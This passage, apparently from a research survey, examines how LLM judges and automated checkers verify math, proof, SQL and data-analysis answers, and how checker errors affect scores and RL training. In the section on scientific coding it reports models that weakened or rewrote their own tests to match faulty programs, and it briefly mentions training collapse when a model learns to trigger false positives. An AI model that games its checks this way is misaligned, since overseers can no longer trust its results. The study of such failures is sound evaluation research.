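The scripts found real mistakes. In a cosmology problem, recomputing an integral showed that a solution's result was wrong by a factor of σ, the standard deviation. But SymPy covers only part of the mathematics that physicists use. The checker could test algebra and ordinary derivatives and integrals, and partly test limits and approximations. It couldn't reliably test general tensor calculations in relativity or advanced path integrals in quantum field theory, and it sometimes penalised correct steps of these kinds because it couldn't verify them.

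### When tools don't help

Code can also lower a judge's accuracy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge, built around GPT-4o, that chooses between two responses. It first determines whether the responses call for fact-checking, running code or checking mathematics, then runs the chosen tools and uses their reports to make its choice. If no tool fits, it returns the verdict of an ordinary judge.

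On 483 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems from RewardMATH, GPT-4o with a short prompt picked the right solution 75.4% of the time without the tools and 92.8% with them. With a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it scored 87.9% without the tools and 92.6% with them. The longer prompt therefore provided most of the improvement, and adding the tools to it gained about five percentage points.

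The tools helped little on 116 school math problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o had failed to solve. The judge had to choose between GPT-4o's wrong answer and the correct one, and with tools it was right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The longer prompt without tools did better than every version with them. School arithmetic is easy to compute, so GPT-4o probably had trouble understanding the questions, and running code can't help with that.

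The results for programming were just as uneven. On a set of competition problems, judges without tools picked the correct program in only 26 to 42% of pairs, because they preferred faulty programs that GPT-4 had written. Running the code raised accuracy to about 71%. On easy programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running code introduced new errors, and these judges had few mistakes for it to correct.

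Findeis and colleagues also gave GPT-4o an interpreter and web search without the surrounding steps. Its accuracy didn't noticeably improve, and it often failed to give its verdict in the required form. Xu and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-8B an interpreter without training it to use one lowered its average across five tasks from 61.1% to 56.7% when it scored responses one at a time. More capable models seem to need less help. With no special training as a judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash improved from 74.8% to 78.0% when comparing pairs of responses, although on some other benchmarks it kept calling the interpreter until it ran out of turns.

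Small models may gain the most from code if the system runs it for them. *T1* (2025) reports that small models struggle to verify calculations even after learning from larger judge models. It therefore uses a tool such as a code interpreter to discard some candidate answers before the small model makes the final check. With this method and repeated sampling, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion on the MATH benchmark.

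### What the checks cost

Training a judge to use code is cheap. Xu and colleagues estimate that it cost about $690 for the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero and $340 for the distilled version, of which $130 was for the teacher's examples. They also found that TIR-Judge took no longer to reach a verdict than the text-only judges they compared it with, because its training favoured short judgments with few tool calls.

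Thorough checking takes much more computation. Zhang and colleagues' two-way judge wrote 8,349 tokens per solution, compared with 2,560 for the original Qwen3-4B, and took 323 seconds instead of 119 on one processor handling 128 solutions at a time. It ran only 1.6 programs per solution, so most of the extra computation went into the text it wrote over 11 rounds. Choosing among 128 solutions this way takes more than a million tokens per problem. Using only the forward agent halves the computation.

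Gao and colleagues saved some work by grouping solutions whose final formulas gave the same values at five test inputs, then checking one solution from each group. But they repeated each check ten times, so checking a typical solution took about 68 SymPy scripts. The majority vote needed no scripts, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it answered only one fewer problem correctly.

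## When does a judge's own code check the wrong thing?

Suppose a question asks for all real x with x³ = x, and a response gives only x = 1. The judge's code substitutes 1 into both sides and finds them equal, so the judge accepts the response. But x³ − x factors into x(x − 1)(x + 1), so −1 and 0 are solutions too. The code ran without errors and correctly confirmed that 1 is a solution, but it didn't check whether there were others.

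Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, distinguishes two properties that a judge's test might establish. If P(x) means that x solves the equation, and C is the set of values in the response, they are:

- correctness: P(c) holds for every c in C
- completeness: every real x for which P(x) holds is in C

The answer {1} is correct but incomplete, while {−1, 0, 1, 2} is complete but incorrect. Substitution tests only correctness.

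To check that an answer includes every solution, the judge can solve the equation or, if it is a polynomial equation, just count the solutions. Sturm's theorem gives an exact way to count a polynomial's distinct real roots, so a program can find that x³ − x has three without solving for them.

### Five ways for a wrong answer to pass

The judge may misread the question. SymPy lets a programmer declare a variable positive, which makes sense if x is a length. If the judge does this for x³ = x when the question asks for all real solutions, SymPy returns only 1 and omits 0 and −1. The judge then accepts the incomplete answer {1}, even if it compares complete solution sets.

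Some tests pass every right answer but also pass some wrong ones. When a question asks for all solutions, substituting the proposed solutions back in doesn't show whether any are missing. Checking the individual steps of a solution can also miss an error, since every step can be valid in a solution to a different problem. Such tests are still worth running. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), checks that needed little compute ran while a model was reasoning and alerted it to inconsistencies. After the alerts, the model corrected 21 to 51% of the wrong answers in which a check had found a violation.

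Sometimes the judge treats a finite search as a proof. Suppose the question is whether x² − 61y² = 1 has a solution in positive integers, and the response is no. A program that tries every y up to a million finds no solution, but there is one with y = 226,153,980.

Numerical methods can also introduce errors. The equation x³ − 3x + 2 = 0 has the solutions −2 and 1. Many root-finding programs look for sign changes in the function. The graph crosses the x-axis at −2 but only touches it at 1, so such a program finds only −2, and the judge accepts {−2} as the complete solution set.

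Finally, the judge can misread correct output. If a program prints −1, 0 and 1, the judge might accept the answer {1} because 1 is on the list. SymPy's `solve` function returns only 0 and π for sin x = 0, although the equation has infinitely many solutions, so a judge that treats the list as complete would wrongly accept {0, π}.

### Tests that models write for their own programs

Current models make mistakes like these even when they can test their work. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which calculates quantities such as the stress in a structure by dividing it into small pieces. The models could run code, write tests and revise their programs before submitting them. The researchers used other language models to classify what was wrong with the tests for 249 submissions that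 failed an independent evaluation.

| Weakness in the model's testing | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| It left out relevant cases or outputs | 73.1% |
| It relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| The test shared an error with the program | 28.5% |
| The model changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% |
| The model changed the program after the last test | 6.0% |
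| The test allowed too large an error | 4.4% |

Many failures had more than one weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube, and the program then failed on a distorted shape. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was calculating, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. Kimi K3 replaced the correct expected value in one test with a calculation that matched its own wrong output.

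The percentages are approximate because the three models that classified each case agreed completely on only 104 of the 249, and a fourth model decided the rest. The percentages also cover only failed submissions. Successful programs may have had equally weak tests, so the table can't show how often a passing test is misleading.

The same study shows that solving a problem and testing a solution are different skills. In a separate experiment without code execution, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program 87.1% of the time, the best result of 15 models. But on average only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote slightly fewer correct programs (82.4%) but much better tests (82.6%). A developer who chooses a judge by how well it solves problems could therefore choose one that writes worse tests.

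Hamdi and colleagues also paired these two models. One wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code. With Astra writing and Fable testing, 79 of 85 submissions were right, compared with 70 for Astra alone. With the roles reversed, 75 were right, compared with 74 for Fable alone. The models working alone couldn't run code, so even the larger gain may not come from having a separate tester.

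### When the solver writes the check

Suppose a model solves x³ = x by dividing both sides by x, which loses the solution 0, and answers {−1, 1}. If the same model then writes a check, it may start from its simplified equation, x² = 1. A program that finds every solution of that equation will confirm the incomplete answer, so testing for completeness doesn't help when the test repeats the solver's mistake.

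In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, Alwani and Wang tested checks written by the same model that wrote the solutions, using MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. The false acceptance rate was 13.8% overall and rose steadily with difficulty, from 1.4% at the easiest of the five levels to 30.8% at the hardest.

The 13.8% is probably the share of accepted answers that were wrong, not the false positive rate, because the margin of error is too narrow for a rate based only on wrong answers. That share rises when the solver gets fewer answers right, even if the checker's error rates stay the same, so part of the rise from 1.4% to 30.8% may reflect the solver's lower accuracy on hard problems.

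Alwani and Wang's remedy is a system called X-SGRV. A large model from a different family than the solver reads the question but not the solution. It writes a SymPy function that takes an answer and returns a verdict, and the system runs that function in a sandbox. In the x³ = x example, this model's input would not include the division by x. The system also filters the functions using adversarial tests that need no answer key, and accepts an answer only if the functions written by several models agree.

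On 498 of the MATH-500 problems, the strictest version accepted 171 answers (34.3% coverage, counting only acceptances), and all 171 were right. The 95% confidence interval for precision is 97.9% to 100%, so up to about one in 48 accepted answers could still be wrong in the long run. A version that used models from five developers accepted 69 of 175 answers, all of them right.

The drawback to this precision is that the system accepted no answers on the other 327 problems. That may suit someone who wants a few reliable answers and can send the rest to a person. The system is less useful for scoring a benchmark, where a missing verdict on a right answer lowers the score.

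MATH-500 is also an old test that models may have seen in training. Alwani and Wang found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce 54.6% of the test's problems word for word. Coverage fell to between 3% and 12% on AIME 2025 and on 125 problems from competitions held after the solver's training data ended. Some of this fall is desirable, since a solver that gets fewer problems right gives the system fewer correct answers to accept.

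The accepted answers on the new problems were still all correct, but there were very few. Even 12% of 125 problems is only 15, and if all 15 answers are correct, the 95% confidence interval for precision extends down to 78%. At the same coverage, X-SGRV did about as well on these problems as Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, a reward model that scores the steps of a solution without running code, and twice as well as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, another such model.

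### Does a judge from another family help?

X-SGRV hides the solution from the judge, uses a different model family and requires agreement all at once, so its results don't show how much the choice of family matters. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied that choice more directly in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models and nine benchmarks, including AIME, Sudoku and science questions. Their judges saw the answer and reasoned in text without running code.

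Lu and colleagues measure a judge's usefulness by its verifier gain:

gain = precision − the solver's accuracy

A judge's gain is the improvement a developer could expect from sampling new answers until the judge accepts one, with no limit on attempts. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, is then 82%, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. If the judge accepts 60% of the wrong answers instead, precision falls to 69% and the gain to 9 points. In tests with 144 pairs of models, the predicted gain closely matched the actual improvement after ten attempts.

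Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a judge in the same family and most from a judge in another family. Stronger solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers when judging their own work, but slightly less likely when judging other families' work. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more wrong answers one accepted from the other.

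Shared mistakes are one explanation, and the difficulty of the questions is another. A strong model's remaining errors tend to be on hard questions, so any judge might miss them, whereas a judge of other families' answers also sees many errors from weak models that are easy to catch. A fairer comparison has every judge assess the same wrong answers, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) does with six models and questions about medical images. It also adjusts for how lenient each judge is and how convincing each solver's errors are.

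Strong models may also gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their work. The Qwen3 models included phrases like "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This could explain why self-checking helps only a little, but not why a judge accepts more wrong answers from models similar to itself.

Using the same model in a fresh session doesn't seem to be enough. *QED* (2026), a system for proving research-level mathematics, at first used one model to write and check proofs in separate calls. The checker couldn't see the reasoning behind the proof, but it still often missed subtle flaws. The paper gives no error rate, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison across 37 models.

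Even models from different developers share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, n votes are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine votes are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

Shared misreadings limit what agreement among judges can prove. If 5% of wrong answers come from questions that every judge misreads in the same way as the solver, all the judges will accept at least that 5%, no matter how many judges there are.

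### A sound checker given the wrong problem

Yin's *Grading the Graders* shows how a system can fail even when its checking software works. Yin built a SymPy checker with nine kinds of test, such as whether a number is a root or a solution set is complete. It passed all 42 of its unit tests (small cases with known results). Yin then used it in a system in which a language model split a problem into parts and solved them, SymPy checked the solutions, and the model combined them into an answer.

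On 20 problems, the full system got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs. The same language model without the system got all 20 right every time.

Much of the trouble came from what the language model gave the checker. When the model divided a problem incorrectly, SymPy could correctly confirm the solution to a part that didn't belong to the original problem. The model could also change a correct result when it combined the parts after the checks. In one case, it changed the interval [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. An extra check of the final answer caught that mistake, which checks of the individual steps could not have found.

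The final check also missed some errors. One problem asked for the values of a parameter a that make a function's maximum on an interval equal to 3. The system answered only 2, although 0 also works, and the check accepted the incomplete answer after substituting it into the problem. Yin fixed this by having SymPy find the whole solution set and compare it with the answer. In a run where the final check tested only sample values, it passed three wrong answers because the samples didn't include values where those answers fail.

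This small experiment with one system couldn't have shown an improvement in accuracy, because the bare model made no mistakes. It does show that dividing a problem into checkable parts can introduce more errors than the checks remove. The 42 unit tests couldn't reveal this, because a person had supplied the right problem in each one.

### Does a proof checker escape the difficulty?

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks that each proof follows from the rules of logic. A judge could translate the question and answer into a Lean statement, have a model try to prove it, and accept the answer if the kernel accepts the proof.

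This removes several of the earlier failures. The kernel won't accept a finite search as proof of a claim about all integers, and a valid proof doesn't depend on rounding. But the judge still has to write the right statement. For x³ = x, it might write

`∀ x : ℕ, 0 < x → x ^ 3 = x → x = 1`

This means that 1 is the only positive whole number that solves the equation. It is true, so the kernel will accept a proof of it, but the question was about real numbers. Replacing ℕ with ℝ and removing the condition 0 < x gives a false statement, which would reveal the missing solutions.

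Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mismatches like this in five widely used sets of Lean problems. One statement included a condition that nothing could satisfy. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the statement without doing the intended mathematics. In another case, the original problem was wrong because its formula for the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy had two variables swapped. The formula fails for x = 0, y = 1.

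Lean's own conventions can also change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook, even when every symbol looks right. Every division in Lean must have a value, and 2/0 is defined as 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is also 0.

The audit's automated tools produced 4,833 findings, which is different from the number of wrong statements. Many findings are warnings, for example that a statement divides by a number without requiring it to be nonzero, and the audit could count one fault several times because it covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks. The tools proved a serious fault in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample or a contradictory condition, and 208 of those cases came from one benchmark, ProverBench.

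*Ground False* better shows how common the problem can be. In its audit of 367 statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, 104 were false and another 100 were not false but still didn't match the original problem, for a total of 56%. In six other benchmarks, the share that didn't match ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, depending mainly on how carefully people had prepared them.

These faults can make scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 problems with proven faults, before and after correcting the problems. Neither model solved any of the original versions, which were impossible to prove. After correction, one model solved three and the other solved two. But when they tested models on a corrected version of ProofNet, scores fell, because many of the original statements had been too easy. One AI system solved problem 124 in a public list of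 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the Lean version it proved was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

For a judge, a statement that is too weak is more dangerous than one that is impossible to prove, because the weak statement can be proved even when the answer is wrong. With an unprovable statement, the judge will at worst reject a right answer or give no verdict.

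Automated tools catch few of these mistranslations. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested tools that look for counterexamples and contradictory conditions in Lean statements. The tools were right about 45 of the 47 statements they flagged, but they found only 5 to 8% of the statements that didn't match their source. Most of the ones they missed were true and consistent but differed from the source, so a tool that reads only the Lean statement can't find the fault.

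Language models can compare the statement with the original question, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected for testing, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its reports were right. People can make mistakes here too. The audit lists one ProofNet statement as faulty because it leaves out a supposedly essential condition, that a vector space has finite dimension. The theorem is true without that condition, so the Lean statement is correct and more general than the textbook's.

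Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for a system that translates answers into a formal language and then proves them. About 15% of the answers it accepts are therefore wrong, even though each has a formal proof.

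## Can data-analysis answers be checked the same way?

A program can compare two numbers from a data analysis just as it compares two answers to a mathematics problem. The correct number is harder to determine, because it depends on the data, how the analyst cleaned them, and conventions the question may not mention.

Take the numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 5, and their squared differences from the mean add up to 32. To get the standard deviation, an analyst divides this sum by either n, the number of values, or n − 1, and takes the square root:

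√(32/8) = 2  or  √(32/7) ≈ 2.14

To calculate a standard deviation, the sum of squared deviations from the mean is divided by the number of values, n, if the data are complete, or by n − 1 if they are a sample from a larger population. The Python library NumPy divides by n by default, while pandas, another Python library, divides by n − 1. If a question just asks for "the standard deviation" and the reference answer is 2.14, calculated with n − 1, a strict checker rejects an answer of 2, calculated with n from the same data, even though that answer is defensible.

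A looser tolerance is a poor remedy, because it would have to be about 7% here, which would let through many real mistakes. The problem shrinks in large datasets, because the two results differ by a factor of √(n/(n − 1)). With 5,000 values, the difference is only about 0.01%.

Other conventions matter at any size. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a review of a benchmark for building data pipelines, describes a column defined only as "The GNP growth rate of the country." For Aruba, the model being tested gave 0.0441 and the reference answer was 4.41. All 178 of the model's values in the column were exactly 100 times smaller than the reference values, because the model had written fractions and the reference used percentages. The review attributes the failures in 23.6% of the 660 columns it analysed to the evaluation rather than the model, and gives this column as a typical case.

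### Comparing the results of two queries

Much of the research on checking data analysis concerns SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In a text-to-SQL task, a language model translates a question into a SQL query. Two queries can look different and mean the same thing, so most benchmarks use execution match, which runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the tables they return.

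Suppose the question is "Which customers have placed more than 5 orders?" and the database contains these customers:

| Customer | Orders |
|---|---|
| Ana | 3 |
| Ben | 4 |
| Chloe | 7 |
| Dev | 9 |

The reference query selects customers with more than 5 orders, and the model's query selects customers with at least 5. Both return Chloe and Dev, so the checker accepts the model's query even though it is wrong. It would have rejected the query if any customer had exactly 5 orders.

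Execution match can also reject good answers. If the reference query returns only customers' names and the model's query also returns their number of orders, the tables don't match, even though many users would welcome the extra column. Two correct results can also differ in row order, because a SQL query that doesn't specify an order can return its rows in any order. And if Chloe and Dev had tied for the most orders with 9 each, two reasonable queries for the customer with the most orders could return different names.

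Benchmark designers can avoid some of these rejections by ignoring differences that usually don't matter. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark, compares the two tables as sets of rows, as Klopfenstein, He and colleagues explain in *SpotIt* (2025). The checker therefore ignores row order, but it also accepts a list that repeats some rows, or an unsorted list when the question asks for a ranking.

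### Testing on many databases

Running the queries on more databases can reduce false positives. In *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) made a small set of test databases for each reference query in Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark. They first generated an average of 94 variants of each query, each with one change, such as replacing ≥ with > or 34 with 33. Then they filled databases with random values and values close to the constants in the query. They kept a database only if the reference query and some variant gave different results on it but the same results on every database already kept.

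On Spider's own databases, 5% of the variants gave the same results as the reference queries. After 1,000 random databases, less than 1% still did, and most of those meant the same as the reference query. The final test suites had an average of 42 databases per query. Running all the reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

Zhong and colleagues then rescored the queries of 21 text-to-SQL models. Checking on one database had made the models' scores 6.5 percentage points too high on average, and 11.0 points too high on the hardest questions. They call these figures false positive rates, but the percentages are of all queries, not just the wrong ones. If a model gets 60% of its queries right, 6.5 points is 16% of its wrong queries.

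Random databases can still miss a difference that appears only when values happen to coincide. One query in Spider counts the dogs that are younger than average. A database can distinguish it from a query that counts dogs of average age or younger only if some dog's age is exactly the average, and random values rarely produce one.

Random databases can also be unrealistic. In a table of basketball results, "team A won" and "team A scored more points" mean the same thing, but the database's structure doesn't enforce this. A random database might therefore contain a win for the team with fewer points, and the checker would then reject a query that is right for every real game.

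### Searching for a database that separates two queries

SpotIt searches for a separating database directly. It translates both queries into logical constraints, adds the constraint that their results differ, and passes them all to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all the constraints. For example, to separate "id greater than 1" from "id greater than 2", the solver finds a table with a single row whose id is 2. SpotIt then runs both queries on that database to confirm that the results differ.

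No algorithm can decide in general whether two SQL queries always return the same result, so SpotIt searches only databases of limited size. Klopfenstein and colleagues allowed up to five rows per table. That is just enough for the orders example, because a customer with exactly 5 orders takes up five rows of the orders table, but too few to distinguish "more than 10 orders" from "at least 10". Raising the limit above three rows exposed few additional differences in BIRD, so such cases seem to be rare there.

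Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to queries that ten text-to-SQL methods had written for 1,533 BIRD questions. They also tried each separating database on the other methods' queries. The methods scored 10.2 to 14.3 points lower than under BIRD's own check. The leading method dropped from 71.3% to 57.8%, and from first place to fourth. The solver usually found a separating database within a few seconds. It couldn't handle about 3 to 6% of the query pairs that had passed BIRD's check, so it may have missed some differences.

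Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leading method's newly rejected queries and judged the model's query to be at fault in only 26% of cases. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the reference query was wrong. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 newly rejected queries were real mistakes. Accepting those mistakes had raised the method's original score by about 3.5 points, much less than the 13.5 points by which the score fell.

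One question asked for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query's condition was roughly "the result is not '-' or '+-'", but the way it was written made the database ignore the second value. The model's query excluded both values. On BIRD's database the two queries happened to return the same date of birth, so comparing their results would not have revealed the error.

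One ambiguous question was how many male patients with a certain diagnosis had not stayed in hospital. The first query counted patients, the second counted examinations, and both returned 2. Either query could be right, depending on whether the user wants to know about patients or the hospital's workload.

SpotIt can also produce unrealistic databases if its rules permit them. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) describes a later version that lets users specify which data can occur. If the reference query is wrong, though, a better search makes the checker more likely to reject a correct query, because it enforces the match to the reference more strictly.

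### Wrong reference queries

Faulty reference queries are common. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited 498 BIRD questions and all 121 questions with public reference queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark with more complicated databases. They built SAR-Agent, a judge that reads the question and the reference query, runs its own queries on the database and reports any faults. Two people independently assessed every fault it reported. The team then looked for similar faults elsewhere and added errors from an earlier audit.

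They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions (62.8%). In both benchmarks, the most common cause was a misunderstanding of the database. For example, one BIRD database stores an event's budget in several rows, and some reference queries did not add them up. Other errors involved outside knowledge. Several queries left out Formula 1 drivers marked "+1 Lap", although these drivers finished the race, one lap behind the winner. In Spider, one query swapped latitude and longitude.

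About 30% of the faulty BIRD examples had an ambiguous question, sometimes along with other errors, so these rates don't mean that over half of the reference queries return a wrong answer. The rate also depends on how thoroughly the auditors check and what they count as an error. The earlier audit found errors in only 32.3% of the same 498 questions.

The questions used for training are no better. For *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) took a random sample of 600 examples from BIRD's training set and had to correct 372 of them (62%). One person proposed each correction and another checked it. Zhu and Kang also worked on the other audit and probably applied similar standards, so this result is only partly independent support for that audit's high rates. Still, 62% is far above the 1% or less that auditors found in GSM8K's answers.

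To see how the errors affected scores, Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, of which 48 needed changes. They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on both versions:

| System | Original rank | Rank after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

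CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81% after the reference queries were corrected. In several cases, its queries had counted each item once, as the question required, while the reference queries had counted duplicates. In the SpotIt study, which used a stricter comparison but kept the uncorrected reference queries, CHESS stayed ninth out of ten.

On average, 16.4 of a system's verdicts changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. So the average score rose by only about 8 points, although about a quarter of the verdicts changed. Some of those changes came from rewritten questions, which could lead a system to write a different query.

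The ranks on the original 100 questions closely matched those on BIRD's full development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order. Their correlation with the ranks after the corrections was only 0.32. With only 100 questions, though, a few verdicts can move a system several places. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly. The corrections may also favour some systems, because Jin and colleagues revised the examples until they and SAR-Agent agreed, and SAR-Agent relied on o3.

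For six of the questions, they also had to add rows to the database so that wrong queries would stop passing. One reference query sorted lap times as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:05". The original data contained no lap long enough to expose the mistake, so they added one.

### Scoring answers written in words

Many data-analysis benchmarks require an answer but no particular method, so the model might use SQL, Python or both. The checker then receives only a number, a name or a list.

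One solution is to state the conventions in the question. *InfiAgent-DABench* (2024) adds constraints and format requirements to its 257 questions about data files so that each will have one definite answer. *Data Interpreter* (2024) reproduces a prompt from this benchmark with the instruction not to remove outliers or change the data first. A similar instruction could specify the divisor for a standard deviation. Such instructions make the answer easier to check, but the model no longer has to make choices that are part of an analyst's job.

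*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) has over 450 tasks based on the work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. Each task includes instructions for formatting the answer, such as how many decimal places to give. The checker removes currency symbols, compares numbers with a small tolerance, usually ignores the order of a list and accepts text that is more than 95% similar to the reference answer.

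The details of such rules affect which answers are accepted. The paper gives the numerical tolerance as 10⁻⁴ in its description and 10⁻² in its pseudocode. If the reference answer is 2.138 and the model writes 2.14, the smaller tolerance rejects it and the larger one accepts it. The similarity rule can accept a long answer that is wrong by one important character. For example, it would accept "1 January 2023 to 31 March 2024" when the correct period ends in March 2023.

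Egg and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with human judgements on 75 answers and found no disagreements. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 4%, because a checker with a 4% error rate would still have a 5% chance of making no errors in 75 answers. The best model in early 2025 scored 14.55% on the hard tasks. If the checker accepted 4% of wrong answers, those answers would account for about 3.5 percentage points of that score.

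*LongDS-Bench* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and gives it stricter instructions. Unless the task specifies a tolerance, numbers must match exactly apart from trailing zeros, so the judge would reject 2.14 for 2.138. The judge may accept a different order only for tied items in a ranking, which handles ties better than ignoring order altogether.

The Data Agent Benchmark (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*) is more lenient. Each of its 104 questions has its own script, which searches the whole response for the correct answer. Two of the researchers solved every question independently and tested every script, which should catch many errors in the reference answers and the comparisons.

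But the scripts accept a response that contains the right answer even if it also contains wrong ones. If a question asks which books have a perfect average rating, a model could list every book in the database and pass. A response that gave the standard deviation as "2 or 2.14, depending on the divisor" would also pass, which seems fair. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that detecting the extra errors would take a person or a language model. Because the best system they tested scored 57%, few systems can have relied heavily on this loophole, but the scores could still be somewhat too high.

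All these benchmarks leave out much of what analysts do. Ma and colleagues, for example, excluded questions like "why are my sales going down?" because they have no single stable answer.

### Running, reproducing and choosing a method

If an analysis runs without errors, its code works on the data. If someone else can repeat it and get the same number, the result is reproducible. Neither check shows that the method suits the question.

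Suppose one book has one 5-star review and another has nine 3-star reviews. The average of the two books' ratings is 4, while the average of the ten reviews is 3.2. Both calculations run and are reproducible, but only 3.2 is right if the question asks for the average review. Ma and colleagues found a real response that averaged the books' ratings instead of the reviews. They classify 31% of the wrong answers in their benchmark as planning errors, which even perfect code could not have fixed.

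*DAComp* (2025) describes a model that left out two of the data sources it needed. It analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, which made all its later results invalid. Rerunning its code would have given the same results. A judge could have found the mistake only by checking which records the question required.

Some researchers have language models repeat an analysis without seeing the original code. In *AIRepr* (2025), one model analyses the data and describes its method. Another model tries to reach the same conclusion using only that description and basic information, such as file names. This can reveal a missing step or an unstated choice. Given only the instruction "compute the standard deviation", the two models might get 2 and 2.14 because one divides by n and the other by n − 1. But if the description specifies dividing by n when the data are a sample, the models will agree on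 an unsuitable answer.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) applies the idea to published research. A model with access to Python reanalyses each study five times, and the researchers compare the average effect size from these runs with the published one and with results from human analysts. The human results are valuable because they show how much competent analysts differ. But averaging can hide disagreement between runs. If the five runs give effects of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, their average is 0.4, although four of the five are far from it.

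These comparisons measure agreement between analyses. To measure how often a judge accepts an unsuitable method, researchers need analyses that experts have already labelled as suitable or unsuitable. The SQL audit comes close, because people checked SAR-Agent's reports. They confirmed 228 of its 274 reports of faulty examples on BIRD (83%) and 70 of 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow (89%). SAR-Agent also found 138 of the 161 errors from the earlier audit, at a cost of $0.44 per BIRD example.

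A much larger share of SAR-Agent's reports would be wrong on a benchmark with fewer errors. It correctly reported 228 of the 263 known errors in the BIRD questions (87%) and raised false alarms on up to 46 of the other 235 examples (20%). At those rates, if 5% of a benchmark's examples were faulty, about four in five of SAR-Agent's reports would be wrong. The true rates may be worse, because the people who checked the reports had read SAR-Agent's reasons first, and both they and SAR-Agent may have missed some errors.

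Judging a whole analysis is probably harder than judging one query. Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 read failed attempts and decide whether the plan, the choice of data or the code was at fault. When one of the researchers checked 30 of its verdicts, 20 matched the researcher's own exactly, 3 matched partly and 7 didn't match. GPT-5 read the attempts without redoing the analysis, so a judge that ran its own code might do better.

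Code can help assess a method that depends on a fact about the data. A judge can check whether joining two tables has duplicated any rows, or whether a few extreme values determine an average. It can also repeat the analysis with another reasonable choice to see whether the conclusion changes. But no program can tell from the numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 alone whether they are a whole population or a sample.

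## What do errors the model cannot exploit do to training?

Checker errors that a model can't exploit usually slow training or lower the accuracy the model reaches. They include random false positives, which the model can't predict, and false negatives, which don't raise its reward. The harm depends partly on how often these errors occur and partly on whether the same error recurs each time the question comes up in training. If the model instead learns a reliable way to trigger false positives, training can collapse.

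### One mistake in a group of eight

The table again uses a GRPO group of eight responses, two of them correct. It repeats the advantages with no mistake and with one false negative, and adds the advantages with one false positive.

| Checker's mistake | Accepted responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 (two right) | −0.58 (six wrong) |
| Rejects a right response | +2.65 (one right) | −0.38 (one right, six wrong) |
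| Accepts a wrong response | +1.29 (two right, one wrong) | −0.77 (five wrong) |

With no mistake, right responses score 2.31 more than wrong ones. The average difference falls to 1.51 with the false negative and 1.72 with the false positive. The false negative reduces the difference more here because it affects one of only two right responses, while the false positive affects one of six wrong ones.

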